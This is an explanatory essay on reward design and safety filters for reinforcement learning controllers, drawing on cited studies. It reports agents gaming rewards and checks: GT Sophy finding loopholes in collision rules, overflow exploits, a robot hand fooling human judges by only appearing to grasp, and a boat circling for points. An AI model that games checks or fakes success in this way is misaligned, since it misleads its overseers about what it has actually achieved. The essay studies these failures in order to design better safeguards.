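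Assigning blame for a collision is hard even in a video game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) presented GT Sophy, Sony's racing agent. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* explains that the simplest way to discourage collisions is to penalise the agent whenever it is involved in one. But that also penalises it when another driver hits it from behind.

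The team therefore looked for rules that would penalise the agent only for collisions that were its fault. They considered training a classifier to decide who was to blame, but had too few labelled collisions. Instead they wrote rules by hand, using their data and conversations with the stewards who judge esports races. According to Sony AI, the agent found loopholes in every version and could still collide with opponents.

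Engineers can sometimes assign responsibility before training. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, analysed a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The wingman is responsible for avoiding a collision, and the lead has to fly a planned manoeuvre within set bounds. A designer could then penalise the network for a collision only if the lead stayed within those bounds, and staying within them would be a requirement on the lead's pilot. This works for two aircraft with a shared plan and no other traffic nearby, but passengers on a railway platform have not agreed to any such bounds.

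### Meeting the predicate without avoiding the hazard

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies programs that generate several outputs and pick one that passes a learned safety check. It defines *safety hacking* as the case where the chosen output passes the check but violates the true safety constraint. The definition also fits a policy that satisfies a hand-written predicate while the hazard remains.

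GT Sophy, a reinforcement learning agent, is documented to have got around a safety penalty. An older case comes from evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the programs with the best scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts how Feldt tried in 1997 to evolve software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Programs scored better when they put less stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. The search produced near-perfect scores almost immediately, because the programs applied forces so large that the number overflowed to zero, which the simulator treated as no stress.

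Adding up a hazard measure over time can also create a loophole. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), an agent earned reward for creating risky situations around a mobile robot, so that engineers could find collisions before deployment. It learned to stay in the laser scanner's zone, where it collected reward for medium risk at every step without causing a collision. Ending such episodes early only reduced the problem. Scoring each episode by its riskiest moment removed it, and the agent then found more collisions and a wider variety of them. A penalty meant to make a controller avoid danger can have the same flaw. If a designer adds up risk over time, 100 steps at a risk of 0.1 count as much as ten steps at a risk of 1.

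Replacing the predicate with a human judge doesn't necessarily help. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning. In one, people watched video clips and judged whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth.

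Knox and colleagues suggest checking for loopholes by taking a recorded run that contains the bad behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the bad version earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. The check takes little effort, but somebody has to notice the behaviour first. It also applies to only one environment at a time. Dharna and colleagues describe a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon endlessly, hitting targets as they reappeared, and outscored human players by 20% without finishing the race. They think the same reward would probably not have had this effect on a track without the lagoon.

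An agent can also become more dangerous by obeying a penalty. In *Multi-Agent Car Parking using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), seven simulated cars lost points for turning sharply at speed, which was meant to make their driving safer. As the penalty increased, the cars drove more slowly and turned less, but they crashed more often because they could no longer swerve out of danger. A hazard analysis of the penalty might have caught this, since "the car does not steer away from an obstacle" is an ordinary unsafe control action.

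### Doing nothing

Abstaining isn't safety hacking under the definition above, but an agent that does nothing is useless. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a benchmark for unwanted side effects, agents with larger penalties tended towards inaction and never completed their goals.

In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a simulated car earned points equal to its speed at each step and lost 100 points per collision. The designers gave it a minimum speed, partly because it could otherwise avoid collisions by standing still. A minimum speed is fine in a simple simulation, but stopping is often the safest thing a real car can do.

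*Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) instead subtracts a constant from the reward at every step. The designers set it so that a vessel moving along its path at 10% of full speed, with no obstacles nearby, receives a net reward of zero. The vessel can still stop, but its reward is negative while it waits.

A penalty for waiting can also make an agent less safe. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm has to reach a goal without touching any pillars, and it loses points at every step for time and for its distance from the goal. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and agents without an extra penalty for approaching a pillar ended up colliding in 100% of episodes. The paper treats this as a failure to learn. A likely reason is that a collision stopped the loss of points,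 as in the lift example with a termination rule. In later runs, the simulated arm could pass through pillars but lost points for every step inside one.

The platform screen door's analysts did better by counting a door that stays shut as a hazard. The reward designer still has to decide how much this hazard matters compared with an injury.

### Pointing to the rule

A safety engineer who has to defend a system normally links each hazard to whatever controls it. For a conventional controller, that may be a line of code. Hobbs and colleagues planned to control collisions with a filter that replaces the network's chosen action $u_{\text{des}}$ with the closest acceptable one:

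$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u}\; \lVert u_{\text{des}} - u \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad BC_i(x,u) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } i$$

Here $x$ is the state of the aircraft and each $BC_i$ is a barrier constraint, like the one that limited how fast the reactor could approach 355 K. If constraint 3 keeps the aircraft apart, an engineer can identify it, check its derivation and test it separately.

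No part of the network corresponds to constraint 3. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that an agent's control logic is spread across the whole network, so they can find correlations between conditions and failures but have only a limited understanding of the causes. Maintenance is also harder, because if an engineer raises one penalty and retrains, all the weights may change, and earlier test results for the other hazards no longer apply.

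Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose developers could not explain many of its moves. They raise the possibility that a learning system could update its own safety case as it changes, but call the idea "highly contentious". One obvious objection is that the system would produce the evidence for its own approval.

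A more modest option is to trace each reward term's effect on the agent's behavior. For each hazard, the engineer records the reward term, the training scenarios meant to exercise it, and how often the hazard occurs in agents trained with and without that term. This would show whether the penalty worked, but not where in the network it took effect. The sepsis team could not have filled in such a record because it changed an input and a loss term together.

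### Analysing the trained policy

Engineers usually carry out a hazard analysis on a design. Bragg and Habli explain that a traditional safety argument rests on predictions made at the design stage about how the system will behave, and that confidence in the argument falls if those predictions stop holding. Training can invalidate them particularly quickly because it can produce behaviour that nobody designed, such as the drone's excessive avoiding manoeuvres and the parked cars' tendency not to swerve.

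Bragg and Habli propose an argument that the system is in a safe configuration, that it can change its behaviour without introducing new hazards, that it can move safely to a fail-safe state if it can't, and that the fail-safe state is itself safe. They leave the evidence for all four claims to later work. They had in mind systems that keep learning in use, but the second claim also applies to a policy that engineers retrain and then freeze, because any retraining could introduce a hazard, even retraining meant to remove one.

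A StarCraft case from Dharna and colleagues shows why one repeat may not be enough. Agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which could regenerate their shields. The agents learned to let the shields recover before attacking again. After the designers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

RL-STPA repeats the analysis in rounds, but each round can find hazards only in the situations it tests. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare cases and needs a lot of computation.

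### Enforcing limits outside the policy

Many engineers conclude from these losses that a reward term can't support a safety claim, so something other than the policy has to enforce limits. Hobbs and colleagues take this approach, citing an estimate that testing an autonomous controller thoroughly enough could take hundreds of billions of hours. In their plan, a filter independent of the network enforces the limits, and the network trains with "soft" safety constraints that are desirable but not required. The test aircraft also has its own monitor, which switches off the experimental controller at set limits, and a safety pilot who can take over at any time.

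Others argue that training on hazards still matters because it reduces how often the safeguard has to act. If the safeguard sometimes fails, then roughly

$$\text{accident rate} \approx \text{demands on the safeguard per hour} \times \text{probability of failure per demand}$$

If a filter fails once in 10,000 demands, it will fail about every 100 hours under a policy that needs it 100 times an hour, and about every 10,000 hours under one that needs it once an hour. This assumes that the filter is no more likely to fail in the situations the policy tends to create, an assumption engineers would have to test.

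There is good evidence that such training changes the policy. In *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023), a simulated ship trained with a safety filter that prevented collisions, so an ordinary collision penalty could not affect what it learned. After training, the researchers switched the filter off and tested the ship in 100 random environments. It avoided collisions in 23% of episodes when trained without a safety penalty, and in 94% when trained with a penalty for activating the filter. A penalty based on its distance sensors worked even better. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) found that larger penalties for interventions made a simulated running robot safer after training but lowered its task reward.

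Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, ran a more detailed experiment. A simulated quadrotor had to follow a figure of eight while staying within limits on position, speed and angle. Some agents trained without a filter and lost a fixed amount for each violation. Others trained with a filter that corrected unsafe actions, and lost an amount proportional to the square of the correction:

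$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{des}} - u_{\text{act}} \rVert^2$$

They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points. The highest possible score was 250.

| Training | Steps with a violation during training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 | 67.0% | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.23% | 213 | 11 |
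| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 100$ | 0.22% | 202 | 202 |

During testing, agents broke limits only when the filter was off. Every version then broke them, but those with larger penalties did so less often. Some violations were to be expected, because the figure of eight itself went slightly outside the position limits.

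The low scores in the last column are more worrying. Agents with a small correction penalty depended on the filter so heavily that they could barely follow the path without it. An analysis of the original design could easily miss this dependence, which would matter if the filter failed in flight. A larger penalty removed the dependence on average, although results at $\alpha = 10$ varied widely.

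The experiment gives less direct evidence about how often the filter had to act. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how abruptly the motor commands changed, since the drone jerks when the filter keeps correcting its controller. This measure fell from 9.4 to 3.0 as $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 100. An ordinary violation penalty of 1, with no filter during training, brought it down to 3.2. So penalties probably reduce the conflict between policy and filter, even when they don't come from the filter.

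The two positions are compatible as long as the filter stays on. Hobbs and colleagues include soft constraints in training, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn against removing the filter even after training with penalties. The positions conflict if someone wants to phase the filter out or count a well-trained policy as a safeguard. The ship's 94% is a big improvement on 23%, but it still leaves a collision in about one episode in 17.

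An outer safeguard is also subject to some of the same losses. A filter that relies on a dirty light curtain will let the door close on a passenger, just as the policy would. Bragg and Habli add that excessive constraints might reduce overall safety, for example by preventing a system from learning the safest response.

Like the reactor's supervisor, the filter needs an accurate model. For flights with a real quadrotor, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured a maximum model error of 0.1267, but there were many outliers, so they designed the filter for errors of up to 0.0515. That may be a sensible compromise for a small drone in a laboratory, but an error above 0.0515 could carry the drone past a limit. Hobbs and colleagues included the filter in their STPA along with the network, so analysts could list "the model error exceeds the filter's allowance" as a loss scenario.
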